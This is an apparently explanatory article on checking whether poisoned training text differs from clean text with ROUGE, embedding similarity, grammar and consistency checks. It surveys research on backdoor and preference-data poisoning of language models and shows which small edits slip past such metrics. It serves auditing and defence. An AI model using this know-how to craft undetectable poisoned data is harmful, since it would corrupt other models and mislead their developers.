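# Checking whether poisoned training text differs from the clean original: ROUGE, semantic similarity, grammar errors and logical consistency

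## What is compared with what, and the three questions involved

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a language model's training text to change how the trained model behaves. Anyone who has both the original text (the clean dataset) and the altered version (the altered dataset) can compare them, and people often use four checks. ROUGE is a family of scores for the words or word sequences that two texts share. Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning as a model estimates it, usually by turning each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and measuring the angle between the two embeddings. A grammar checker counts errors. Logical consistency is the absence of contradiction, either within one text or between a text and its clean original.

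All four checks examine text, but the person running them often wants to know whether training on the altered dataset will harm a model. Much confusion comes from treating a result about the text as a result about the model.

### Training text and the reasons people alter it

Language models learn mostly in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller dataset suited to a task, such as answering questions or classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Attackers often target fine-tuning, according to *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

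Fine-tuning text usually comes with other data. A film review may have a label, and a question may have two replies and a mark showing which one people preferred. A poisoner can therefore change only the label and leave the wording untouched, in which case all four checks would show no difference. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes such attacks in its classification of 65 papers. It also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure itself. Comparing datasets cannot be expected to reveal model poisoning.

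Researchers have studied backdoor poisoning more than any other kind. A backdoor makes a model behave badly only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a sentence or a style of writing. Zhao and colleagues list among the requirements for a working backdoor that the model should perform about as well as a clean one on all other input, so an ordinary accuracy test will usually miss the backdoor.

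Poisoning can also work without a trigger. A model that learns from false statements and broken reasoning may become worse at everything, which is called general degradation. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied a narrower effect. To two public datasets of human preferences, they added replies that praised or disparaged a chosen company or group. The dose (the share of altered texts) was roughly 1 to 5 per cent, and the models trained on the result came to favour such replies.

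Sometimes owners alter their own data because they do not want anyone to train on it. Artists do this to images with the tools Glaze and Nightshade. For text, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a service named Poison Fountain. Website operators forward requests from AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for training) to the service, which returns newly generated prose and code that reads normally but contains errors. Human annotators found at least one defect in 219 of 322 sampled documents. This text has no clean original, because it was not made by altering existing text, whereas an owner who rewrites their own articles before publishing them has an original for each one.

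### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether poisoned text "differs" from clean text may mean asking whether each individual text has changed. This question is about pairs, each made up of a clean text and its altered version. For example, the clean sentence "the museum opens at nine and closes at five" could be altered to "the museum opens at five and closes at nine". Both sentences contain the same nine words and are grammatical, and the altered one does not contradict itself, since a museum may open in the evening. The error can be found only by comparing the facts in the two sentences.

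Or the question may be whether the dataset as a whole has changed. Here no text needs a partner. One regards the clean texts as draws from one probability distribution and the altered texts as draws from another, and tests whether the two distributions differ; if they do, there is a distribution shift. The answer can diverge from the answer about pairs in both directions. If somebody swaps the opening hours in ten notices out of ten thousand, ten pairs differ and the statistics of the dataset hardly move. If somebody deletes every notice about museums, every surviving text is identical to its original and the distribution has shifted all the same. (Deletion is a form of poisoning that Fendley and colleagues single out as understudied.)

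Developers usually care about downstream harm, which is worse or unwanted behaviour in a model trained on the altered dataset, compared with the same model trained on the clean one. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), for example, studies a backdoor that makes models give very long answers. Its main measure compared each poisoned model's answers with that model's own short answers, which could not show whether poisoning had lengthened the short answers too. The researchers therefore also divided the average length of the poisoned model's answers by that of a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, with the trigger absent and both models told to be brief. On one dataset, the ratios for three different triggers were between 97.55 and 108.93 per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

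The four checks line up with these questions as follows.

| Check | Does it need the clean original? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Yes | Whether the wording of each text has changed |
| Semantic similarity | Yes, for a score per pair | Whether the meaning of each text has changed; embeddings of all the texts together can also feed a test for distribution shift |
| Grammar errors | No, but the count means little without a clean baseline | Whether error rates across the dataset have shifted; with pairs, whether a text has gained errors |
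| Logical consistency | Not for contradictions within a text; yes for contradictions of the original | Whether a text is coherent, or whether its claims have changed |

Downstream harm is not in the right-hand column. A bad score on one of the checks may be a reason to suspect harm, but a good score is at most weak evidence against it.

### Who runs the checks, and what they can know

Most published scores come from researchers who altered the text themselves and want to show that the changes are inconspicuous. They have more information than anyone else will, since they have every pair of original and altered texts, know the dose, and have usually trained the model as well. They also choose the metrics and the sample, and they hope to report no difference, a result that a small study can easily produce. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) studies documents planted where a model will look things up,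 rather than training text, but its method also applies to training text. Ten annotators rated 600 documents, 150 of them benign, and flagged 14.7 per cent of the study's own planted documents as suspicious, against 56.7 and 83.3 per cent for two older methods. The planted documents were still rated less coherent than the benign ones, at 3.84 against 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the paper warns against reading its design as proof that people cannot tell them apart.

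A data owner also has the pairs, but uses them to check that the protected text is still fit for human readers. High similarity and few grammar errors show that it is, but not that the protection works. The owner will rarely learn which model trained on the text or how much other text diluted it.

The auditor, who receives a dataset of uncertain history and must decide whether to train on it, is in the worst position because there is no clean copy to compare it with. This rules out ROUGE, similarity scores and checks for contradictions with the original. The auditor can still count grammar errors, look for contradictions within texts and compare the dataset with other text of known origin. Zhang and colleagues studied the output of Poison Fountain under these conditions, using real web pages, source code and technical documentation as baselines. They trained no models on the output, so their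 results show what filters keep or remove, but not whether training on it causes harm.

### Two controls

If the average similarity between clean and altered texts is 0.91, we can't tell whether that is high without knowing what harmless editing would have scored. The rewrite control provides this baseline. People or a model paraphrase a sample of clean texts, and after confirming that the paraphrases keep the meaning, we score them against their originals with the same tools and settings. For the museum sentence, a harmless paraphrase would be "visitors are admitted to the museum from nine until five". Only four of its ten words occur in the original, so a reader who relied on ROUGE without the rewrite control would suspect this true sentence of being heavily altered and think the false one was untouched.

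An auditor without pairs cannot run this control in its strict form but can approximate it with innocent text of the same kind. The results of Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of text matters. They ran Poison Fountain's prose through a reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a public pre-training dataset. The filters kept 13.0 per cent of it, compared with 84.8 per cent of a sample from FineWeb itself and 0.3 per cent of genuine technical documentation matched for length. The documentation is the closer comparison, because Poison Fountain writes mainly in that style. The FineWeb sample alone would suggest that the filters catch most of the poison, when they were in fact removing text because of its format. Most removals of the poisoned prose came from a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter.

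The clean-clean control repeatedly splits the clean dataset into two random halves and computes the difference between them on the chosen measure. The spread of these differences shows how much two sets of texts differ by chance when neither has been altered. The control works for measures on whole datasets, such as error rates or a statistical distance, but not for ROUGE on pairs, because a text in one half has no counterpart in the other.

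Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, shows why poisoned text needs a clean baseline. In Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, one set of poisoned film reviews had a perplexity of 478.2 and one set of poisoned social-media posts had 481.5. These scores are almost equal, but they differ from their clean baselines in opposite directions. Clean reviews scored 235.3, so the poisoned ones were about twice as hard to predict as normal, while clean posts scored 1,225.5, so the poisoned ones were suspiciously easy to predict. The table gives a single figure for each clean set, with no spread, so a reader cannot tell whether another set of poisoned reviews, at 213.3, differs from the clean reviews by more than chance.

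Baumgärtner and colleagues came closer to a control that compares clean text with clean text. They used a model to produce poisoned replies from preferred replies, and compared pair by pair, the two were highly similar by both ROUGE and embeddings. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token frequencies of the two sets, which is zero when the frequencies match and grows as they differ. It was 0.271 on one dataset and 0.319 on the other, compared with 0.151 and 0.108 between preferred and rejected replies, which are both clean. So although the poisoned replies closely resembled their originals as pairs, the two sets differed more than the two clean sets did. The evidence is weaker on the first dataset, where the gap is about as large as the reported variation (plus or minus 0.116). Preferred and rejected replies are also not a random split, since people chose between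 them for reasons that may show in the wording. Finally, the figures describe the poisoned replies in isolation, and replies that made up only a few per cent of a dataset would change its overall token frequencies far less.

### Where the checks come from

The practice of scoring altered text developed in research on text backdoors, where researchers wanted to show that their altered examples would escape notice. Early triggers were often rare words inserted into a sentence, which made it less fluent, so perplexity and grammar were obvious things to measure. Gan and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, counted the errors flagged by LanguageTool, and measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through a model's internal representations. *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (2023) used the same measures and tools, and a 2024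 survey by Zhao and colleagues lists perplexity, grammar errors and similarity as the usual indicators of "stealthiness". Zhao and colleagues also require that poisoned examples preserve "logical correctness" but name no metric for it.

The indicators do not agree well with one another. In tests by Gan and colleagues, inserted rare words scored highest on similarity but were also the easiest for human readers to spot. In *BadApex* (2025), which used the same three indicators, the method with the best similarity was not the one with the fewest grammar errors. The problem is partly that "stealthiness" has several meanings. Fendley and colleagues found researchers using it for text that is hard to detect, a small amount of poisoned data, correct labels, and a model that still performs well on clean input. They concluded that no single metric can define it for text.

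Baumgärtner and colleagues brought ROUGE and embedding similarity to preference data. A year later, *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) applied ROUGE and several other automatic scores to poisoned film reviews and judged that many of the values had no meaningful interpretation. A crude method that inserts a fixed sentence usually scored highest, even though it tends to break the flow of the text. MAUVE, the only score meant to capture distribution shift, gave oddly small values that the paper calls meaningless.

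Logical consistency is the least documented of the four checks. It appears mainly in work on planted documents that models retrieve. *MIRAGE* (2025) used a language model to rank documents by how likely they were to be poisoned, with contradictory statements and disjointed reasoning among the signs it was instructed to look for. None of these works applies all four checks to one altered dataset. The checks come from several lines of research, none of which provides thresholds for interpreting the four results together.

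## Word overlap: computing and reading ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score machine-written summaries (the candidates) against human-written ones (the references). To check an altered dataset, we use each clean text as the reference and its altered version as the candidate, and score each pair separately.

### The formulas

An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams, which are runs of two. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) sets out the three quantities that people now report for ROUGE-1, and the same formulas work for longer n-grams:

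- recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the clean text
- precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the altered text
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as shared once. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone, which suited measuring how much of a reference summary a machine-generated summary covered. F1 has since become the usual choice.

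ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of the LCS divided by the number of words in the clean text, and precision is that length divided by the number of words in the altered text. Lin combined the two as (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (recall + β² × precision), where a larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, this is F1. All these scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

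### The museum sentences worked out

The clean sentence, "the museum opens at nine and closes at five", has nine words and eight bigrams. Swapping the two hours keeps all nine words, so ROUGE-1 is 9/9 = 1.00. The swap loses only one bigram, "nine and", so ROUGE-2 is 7/8 = 0.875. The longest common subsequence is the seven words "the museum opens at and closes at", so ROUGE-L is 7/9 = 0.78. Precision and recall are equal for all three scores because the two sentences have the same length.

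The harmless paraphrase, "visitors are admitted to the museum from nine until five", has ten words and shares four of them with the original: "the", "museum", "nine" and "five". ROUGE-1 precision is 4/10, recall is 4/9, and F1 is 0.42. The only shared bigram is "the museum", so ROUGE-2 precision is 1/9, recall is 1/8, and F1 is 0.12. The four shared words appear in the same order in both sentences, so ROUGE-L F1 is also 0.42.

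The table adds two more versions, one that stops after "nine" and one that adds "except on mondays" at the end.

| Version | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours swapped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Closing time cut | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Exception added | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

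The false sentence scores higher than the true paraphrase on every measure. ROUGE measures how much of the wording changed, and it gives "nine" no more weight than "at". Longer n-grams don't help, because on ROUGE-3 the swapped sentence drops to 3/7, or 0.43, but the paraphrase drops to zero.

An example in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) shows the same thing with a synonym. "It is freezing today" scores 0.44 on ROUGE-L and zero on ROUGE-2 against "The weather is cold today". Inserting "not" before "cold" in the second sentence gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.91 against the unchanged sentence, with a recall of 1.00.

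### How low harmless rewriting can score

*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) can serve as a control because it reports ROUGE scores for text that was only paraphrased. It used a language model to reword public test questions so that models that had memorised the originals would lose their advantage. The same model checked that the meaning had survived. The paraphrased exam questions averaged 0.46 on ROUGE-1 and 0.23 on ROUGE-2 against their originals, while sentences from film reviews averaged 0.30 and 0.10. So if an altered set of film reviews scores 0.30 on ROUGE-1, that score alone is no reason to suspect anything worse than paraphrasing.

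The method of rewriting matters a great deal. When the researchers translated the film-review sentences into another language and back, ROUGE-1 was 0.52 instead of 0.30. A rewrite control should therefore resemble the suspected alteration in everything except its intent. If a model rewrote the altered texts, then the control should consist of a model's harmless rewrites too. (The paper reports that 100 per cent of its rewrites were equivalent in meaning, but this is true by construction, since a text that failed the check was replaced by its original.)

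*RCMN* (2026) found equally low scores for text that kept its meaning. Models wrote how readers would probably understand a public claim. Their answers scored between 0.228 and 0.387 on ROUGE-L against the reference interpretations, although 84 to 97 per cent were fully equivalent in meaning. The model with the lowest ROUGE-L, Claude Fable 5, had the highest rate of equivalence.

A low score can also come from a paraphrase that went wrong. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. The two texts share only "a" and "you", so their ROUGE-1 is 0.19. A faithful paraphrase could easily score as low.

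High scores are also hard to interpret. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which overlap metrics failed to distinguish between candidates that all scored well, and others in which they were poor measures of a summary's faithfulness to its source. Both weaknesses matter for altered training text, where most pairs may score above 0.9 and a checker needs to find the ones that contain a false statement. *RadEval* (2025) similarly finds that overlap metrics for radiology reports are insensitive both to paraphrase and to clinical correctness. These works all evaluate model-generated text, so they bear on poisoned pairs only by analogy, but the arithmetic of the museum sentences applies to any text.

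### Changes that ROUGE does find

Precision and recall, read separately, show whether a text was cut or extended. After a cut, all the remaining words come from the original, so precision stays at 1.00 while recall falls. After an addition, recall stays at 1.00 while precision falls. For example, if a clean text has 200 words and the altered version keeps only the first 100, precision is 1.00, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. If the altered version keeps all 200 and adds 100 more, precision is 0.67, recall is 1.00 and F1 is 0.80. F1 alone doesn't show whether text was removed or added. Heavy rewriting at constant length lowers both precision and recall.

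ROUGE is also good at finding copied text. Developers have long used n-gram overlap to look for test questions that leaked into training data, as *CLEAN-EVAL* describes. If the texts in a file are no longer in their original order, a data owner can match altered texts to their originals the same way, by scoring each altered text against the clean ones and choosing the one with the highest score.

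*RECOM* (2026) provides evidence that ROUGE can do this kind of coarse sorting. It compared models' answers to Reddit questions with the replies people had posted. For every model and every ROUGE variant, answers scored higher against replies to the same question than against replies to a randomly assigned question. But the scores hardly separated one model from another, and the ranking depended on the variant. One model led on ROUGE-L and a different one led on ROUGE-2. For an altered dataset, the scores of randomly mismatched pairs are a useful floor. If the real pairs score little better than mismatched ones, either the rewriting was very heavy or the pairing is wrong.

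ROUGE is least informative for small edits in long texts. If one word in a 500-word text is replaced with a word that occurs nowhere else in it, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 499/500 = 0.998. The replacement breaks two of the 499 bigrams, so ROUGE-2 is 497/499 = 0.996. All three scores round to 1.00, even if the replaced word was the dose of a medicine. Averaging over a dataset in which most texts are unchanged brings the scores even closer to 1.

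Anyone who has both the original and poisoned texts can learn more from a list of the words that differ than from a ROUGE score, because the list shows whether the changes involve numbers, names or negations. When the two texts have the same length, multiplying that length by 1 minus ROUGE-L gives the number of words outside the longest common subsequence. Reporting "one word in 500" is more informative than reporting a score of 0.998.

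### Settings that change the score

ROUGE has several options, and few papers report which ones they used. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers with ROUGE results. Only 5 per cent listed their settings, and only 20 per cent gave enough detail to reproduce the scores. Grusky also scored one set of news summaries under different configurations, with these effects on a scale of 0 to 100:

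| Change from the baseline | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming switched on | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Common words removed | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Recall reported instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Text not split into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |

For comparison, the five best systems on that task differed by an average of 0.50 points on ROUGE-1. The sizes would be different for altered training text. Recall and F1 are identical when an edit leaves the length unchanged, as with the swapped hours.

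Stemming removes word endings so that "opens" matches "opening". This is reasonable for summaries, but here it hides edits, so stemming is better left off. With it on, "the museum opened on Sundays" would score 1.00 against "the museum opens on Sundays".

Removing common words (stopwords) is riskier. According to the documentation of Google's *ROUGE score* package, the original program's list of about 600 stopwords included numbers and the names of days and months. If "nine" and "five" were on the list, the program would delete them from both museum sentences, which would then score 1.00 on all three measures despite the swapped hours. Google's package does not include stopword removal.

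Tokenisation, the division of a text into words, can also hide a change. By default, Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* replaces every character other than a letter or digit with a space, then splits the text at the spaces. Minus signs and currency symbols disappear, so a pair in which the only change was from "−5" to "5" would score 1.00.

Sentence splitting affects only ROUGE-L. Google offers two versions, rougeL and rougeLsum. rougeL ignores line breaks and finds a single common subsequence across the whole text. rougeLsum treats each line as a sentence, compares every clean sentence with every altered one, and pools the matching words. If someone reorders the steps of a recipe without rewording them, rougeLsum stays at 1.00 and rougeL falls. For altered training text, rougeL is usually more useful, although rougeLsum is closer to what summarisation papers report.

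The software may compute ROUGE incorrectly. Grusky ran 17 packages on about 13,000 summaries and compared their scores with those of the original program. With stemming off, Google's package reproduced every ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and rougeLsum score, but with stemming on, 14 per cent of its ROUGE-1 scores were different. Some other packages shortened texts by default, so a change near the end of a long document might not affect the score. Earlier versions of several packages swapped the reference and candidate. This does not change ROUGE-1 F1, but it swaps precision and recall, so a text with words removed would look like one with words added.

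### High overlap and the claim that filters would fail

Baumgärtner and colleagues found high ROUGE-L and embedding similarity between their poisoned replies and the preferred originals, and inferred that anomaly detection and clustering could not easily filter the poisoned replies out. The similarity is unsurprising, because the researchers had prompted the model that wrote the poisoned replies to stay close to the preferred ones.

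The inference is based on the similarity scores, not on a test of any filter. Such tests seem to be rare. *SAFER* (2025) observes that most studies of poisoned preference data demonstrate a vulnerability without systematically exploring detection.

High similarity within pairs is also the wrong kind of evidence for the claim, because it shows that each poisoned reply is close to its own original, which a filter would normally not have. A filter looks for features that suspicious texts share with one another or that set them apart from the rest of the dataset. An obvious feature to check in this experiment was the name of the company or group that the poisoned replies praised or disparaged, since every added pair contained it. In HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets, which consists of conversations with an AI assistant, the researchers added 2,000 such pairs to about 44,000 existing ones. Counting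 how often each name occurs and comparing the counts with those from similar clean data might well have exposed the poison, even with a ROUGE-L near 1 for every pair. This would work less well with fewer poisoned pairs or a name that is common anyway.

The paper's results show that the poisoned replies differed from their originals in ways that a model could learn. A reward model is trained on preference data to score replies. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models scored the poisoned reply above its original in 87.8 per cent of cases on average, compared with 22.2 per cent for a clean reward model. On the Reddit dataset, the figures were 89.8 and 64.7 per cent. When the researchers replaced the target's name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, the poisoned models' rates fell by 24.0 and 14.4 percentage points, so the name accounted for a good part of the difference. These models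 were trained on labels that marked poisoned replies as preferred, but a filter would have no such labels and might not find the difference.

Length was a weaker clue. Always picking the longer of a poisoned reply and its original identified the poisoned one in 76.8 per cent of cases on HH-RLHF and 56.8 per cent on the Reddit data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An auditor without the originals could still compare the length of each preferred reply with that of the rejected reply beside it. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reply was longer than the rejected one in 73.0 per cent of cases, compared with 58.9 per cent for preferred replies in the clean data. On Reddit, the figures were 61.6 and 62.3 per cent, so this comparison would not have revealed the poisoning.

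## Similarity of meaning: embeddings and BERTScore

ROUGE-1 gave the harmless paraphrase of the museum sentence 0.42 and the false version with swapped hours 1.00. Semantic similarity measures are meant to correct the paraphrase's low score. They compare a model's learned representations of the words, so two texts with few words in common can still score high. They do much less to correct the false version's high score.

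### From a text to a vector

A sentence encoder is a language model trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. It works in three steps:

1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a starting vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each one.
2. The model's layers adjust each vector in light of the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan".
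3. A pooling step reduces the token vectors to a single vector for the whole text. Some encoders average them, and others keep only the vector of a special token added at the start.

The usual way to compare two such vectors, x and y, is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |x|, the length of x, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

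Pooling makes small edits hard to detect. The two museum sentences with swapped hours contain the same tokens, so the encoder's outputs for them differ only because of word order, and pooling can dilute that difference by merging it with the rest of the sentence.

### How BERTScore differs

The measure introduced in *BERTScore* (2019) omits the pooling step and compares the token vectors directly. For precision, we take each token of the altered text, find the most similar token in the clean text, and average these best cosines. For recall, we start from the tokens of the clean text instead. F1 combines the two as it does for ROUGE. (*Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) writes out the formulas.)

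Suppose the clean text is "museum opens early", the altered text is "gallery opens", and the cosines between their tokens are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | museum | opens | early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gallery** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **opens** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The best match for "gallery" is 0.8 and for "opens" 0.9, so precision is 0.85. For the words in the original, the best matches are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, so recall is 0.70 and F1 is 0.77. Recall is lower because "early" has no good counterpart in the altered text. As with ROUGE, a gap between precision and recall can show that somebody removed or added material.

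BERTScore is easily confused with SBERT, a method for training sentence encoders. Some papers report the cosine between two SBERT embeddings as "BERTScore", although the two numbers aren't comparable. Anyone who reports a similarity score should say which one they computed and give the model's exact name, since many models are described as SBERT. For BERTScore, they should also say whether the number is precision, recall or F1, and whether they rescaled it.

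### Why 0.90 can be a poor score

Cosine similarity can in theory range from −1 to 1, but many encoders rarely produce low values, even for unrelated texts. BERTScore's developers found that their scores fell in a limited range and tentatively attributed this to the geometry of the learned embeddings.

This can happen when all the vectors share a large common component. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we add a third entry of 10 to every vector, the cosine of this pair rises to 100/125 = 0.80, although the two have gained only an entry that all the others share. The same addition raises the cosine of a similar pair, (3, 4) and (4, 3), from 0.96 to 0.99. Since the unrelated pair now scores 0.80 and identical vectors score 1, a score of 0.90 is halfway between unrelated and identical.

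The BERTScore paper deals with this by rescaling the scores. For each language and model, it averages the scores of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences and uses that average, b, as the zero point. A raw score R then becomes (R − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how the pairs rank.

For an altered dataset, it's better to adapt this procedure in two ways. The random pairs should come from the dataset itself, because two unrelated film reviews are more alike than a review and a recipe. The upper end of the scale should be the average score of the rewrite control, not 1. The position of the altered pairs is then:

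position = (altered − random) ÷ (rewrite control − random)

The following made-up example shows how the same raw score can mean different things with two encoders.

| | Random pairs | Rewrite control | Altered pairs | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Encoder B | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

With encoder A, the altered texts are much further from their originals than harmless rewrites are, but with encoder B they are slightly closer. The encoder B result doesn't prove that the altered texts are harmless, because changing a single word usually moves an embedding less than a full paraphrase does, even if the change reverses the meaning.

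Averages can also hide a small group of badly altered texts. To find them, we can take the score below which 5 per cent of the rewrite control falls and check what percentage of altered pairs fall below it. If 12 per cent do, some of the texts have probably changed more than harmless editing would explain.

### Encoder, length and unit of comparison

The choice of encoder can reverse the conclusion about whether a corrupted text is similar to the original. In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) used texts from two collections of English learners' writing and one of film reviews. They applied one to five kinds of corruption to each text, including typing errors, deleted words, and words replaced with synonyms or antonyms. They measured the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted versions using embeddings from three models. The "GPT" in their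 results is text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model. For BERT they used the vector of the special token at the start of the text, and for LLaMA an embedding from the end of the model. The table shows the average cosine similarity after one kind of corruption and after five.

| Texts | GPT | BERT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA-19 (learners' essays) | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.32 |
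| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.83 → 0.70 |
| JFLEG (learners' sentences) | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.11 → 0.06 |

On the first two collections, the GPT and BERT similarity scores were between 0.91 and 0.99, which would suggest that the texts had hardly changed. LLaMA's scores for the same texts would suggest serious damage. The GPT and BERT scores fell to about 0.80 on JFLEG, so the high scores depended on the texts as well as the encoder.

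Singh and colleagues concluded that GPT and BERT are robust to corruption that preserves meaning. The scores are weak evidence for this because the paper reports no scores for unrelated texts. If two random essays also scored about 0.90 with these models, 0.91 would be a very low score. Some of the corruptions, such as antonyms, can also change the meaning, as the researchers acknowledge, and in those cases a high cosine means the embeddings failed to capture the change. The corruption was also lighter than five kinds of error might suggest, because the researchers discarded every pair whose Jaccard overlap (the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both) was below 0.7.

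LLaMA's low scores may have been due more to short inputs than to the corruption. When the researchers joined up to ten sentences before embedding them, LLaMA's performance on this test rose by 54 per cent.

Embedding comparisons can also miss changes late in a long text. Every encoder has a maximum input length, which was 512 tokens for the BERT model in this study, and software often drops any text beyond it without warning. If every alteration comes after the cut-off, the two inputs are identical and the cosine is 1.00. To avoid this, one can split both texts into matching passages, score each pair, and report the lowest score alongside the average.

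Splitting also helps with short edits, which get diluted in long texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a 44-word sentence about research grants in which "may be available" was changed to "may very well be available". The cosine between the two versions was 0.96 with the SONAR encoder. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Unchanged text can also hide a change in a fine-tuning record. If a record contains a long question and a short answer, and only the answer has changed, embedding the whole record produces a high score mainly because the question is identical. It is usually better to embed only the answer, or the sentence that contains the change. Single words give too little context, since "nine" and "five" alone don't show which is the opening time. The rewrite control and the random pairs must use the same unit, because shorter units tend to score lower.

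### Negation, swapped roles and changed numbers

Whatever the settings, embeddings are poor at detecting small edits that change what a sentence claims. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured this with 29 encoders. They started from pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other and used a program to alter the meaning of one sentence while keeping most of its words. For example, "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" has the paraphrase "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", and the altered version is "But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it". An encoder fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase. The failure rates across the encoders were:

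| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| A word replaced with its opposite | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
| Roles swapped ("the snake bites the tiger" / "the tiger bites the snake") | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced with a more general one | 9% |

The encoders did much worse when the true paraphrases used different words from the original. A common small encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored 0.92 out of a perfect 1 on the dataset whose paraphrases stayed close to the original wording, but 0.56 on the one with freer paraphrases. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, dropped from 0.95 to 0.80. General rankings are only a rough guide to which encoder to choose, since the correlation between this test and MTEB, a large public benchmark for embeddings, was 0.54.

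Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested changed numbers, which Li and colleagues did not. He examined a program that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and flags the rewrite if the cosine is below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Their cosines were between 0.832 and 0.9997, while those of 15 faithful rewrites were between 0.869 and 0.993. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness, the cosine was 0.9608.

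A different threshold would not have helped much, because the faithful rewrites did not score higher than the harmful ones. Frias measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the harmful rewrites tend to score higher. He used two separately written sets of texts.

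| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Condition deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Changed quantities were therefore harder to detect than negation, the better-known weakness. The sets are small and consist of short software and clinical instructions that a single author generated with a language model, so the exact values may not hold for other text. But the same problem is likely wherever a small edit changes a fact and a rewrite that preserves the meaning changes many words.

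Embeddings do contain some information about such changes, but differences in wording often outweigh it. Frias also built a set of texts in which faithful and unfaithful versions had equal word overlap with the original, and tested nine encoder configurations on it. AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 in telling a complete reversal from a paraphrase with the same overlap. When he instead compared reversals that kept the original wording with agreements that didn't, which is how people would naturally write both, most of the tests gave exactly 0.000.

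A rewrite control should therefore change about as much of the wording as the altered texts do. If the altered pairs have ROUGE-1 scores around 0.95, comparing them with free paraphrases at 0.40 will make almost any alteration seem to preserve the meaning. Light edits, such as replacing one word with a synonym, are a fairer comparison. A correction formula fitted to other data is less reliable. Frias fitted one that combined the cosine with word overlap, and it scored 0.750 on one set of texts but 0.533, close to guessing, on the separately written set.

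### Similarity and performance

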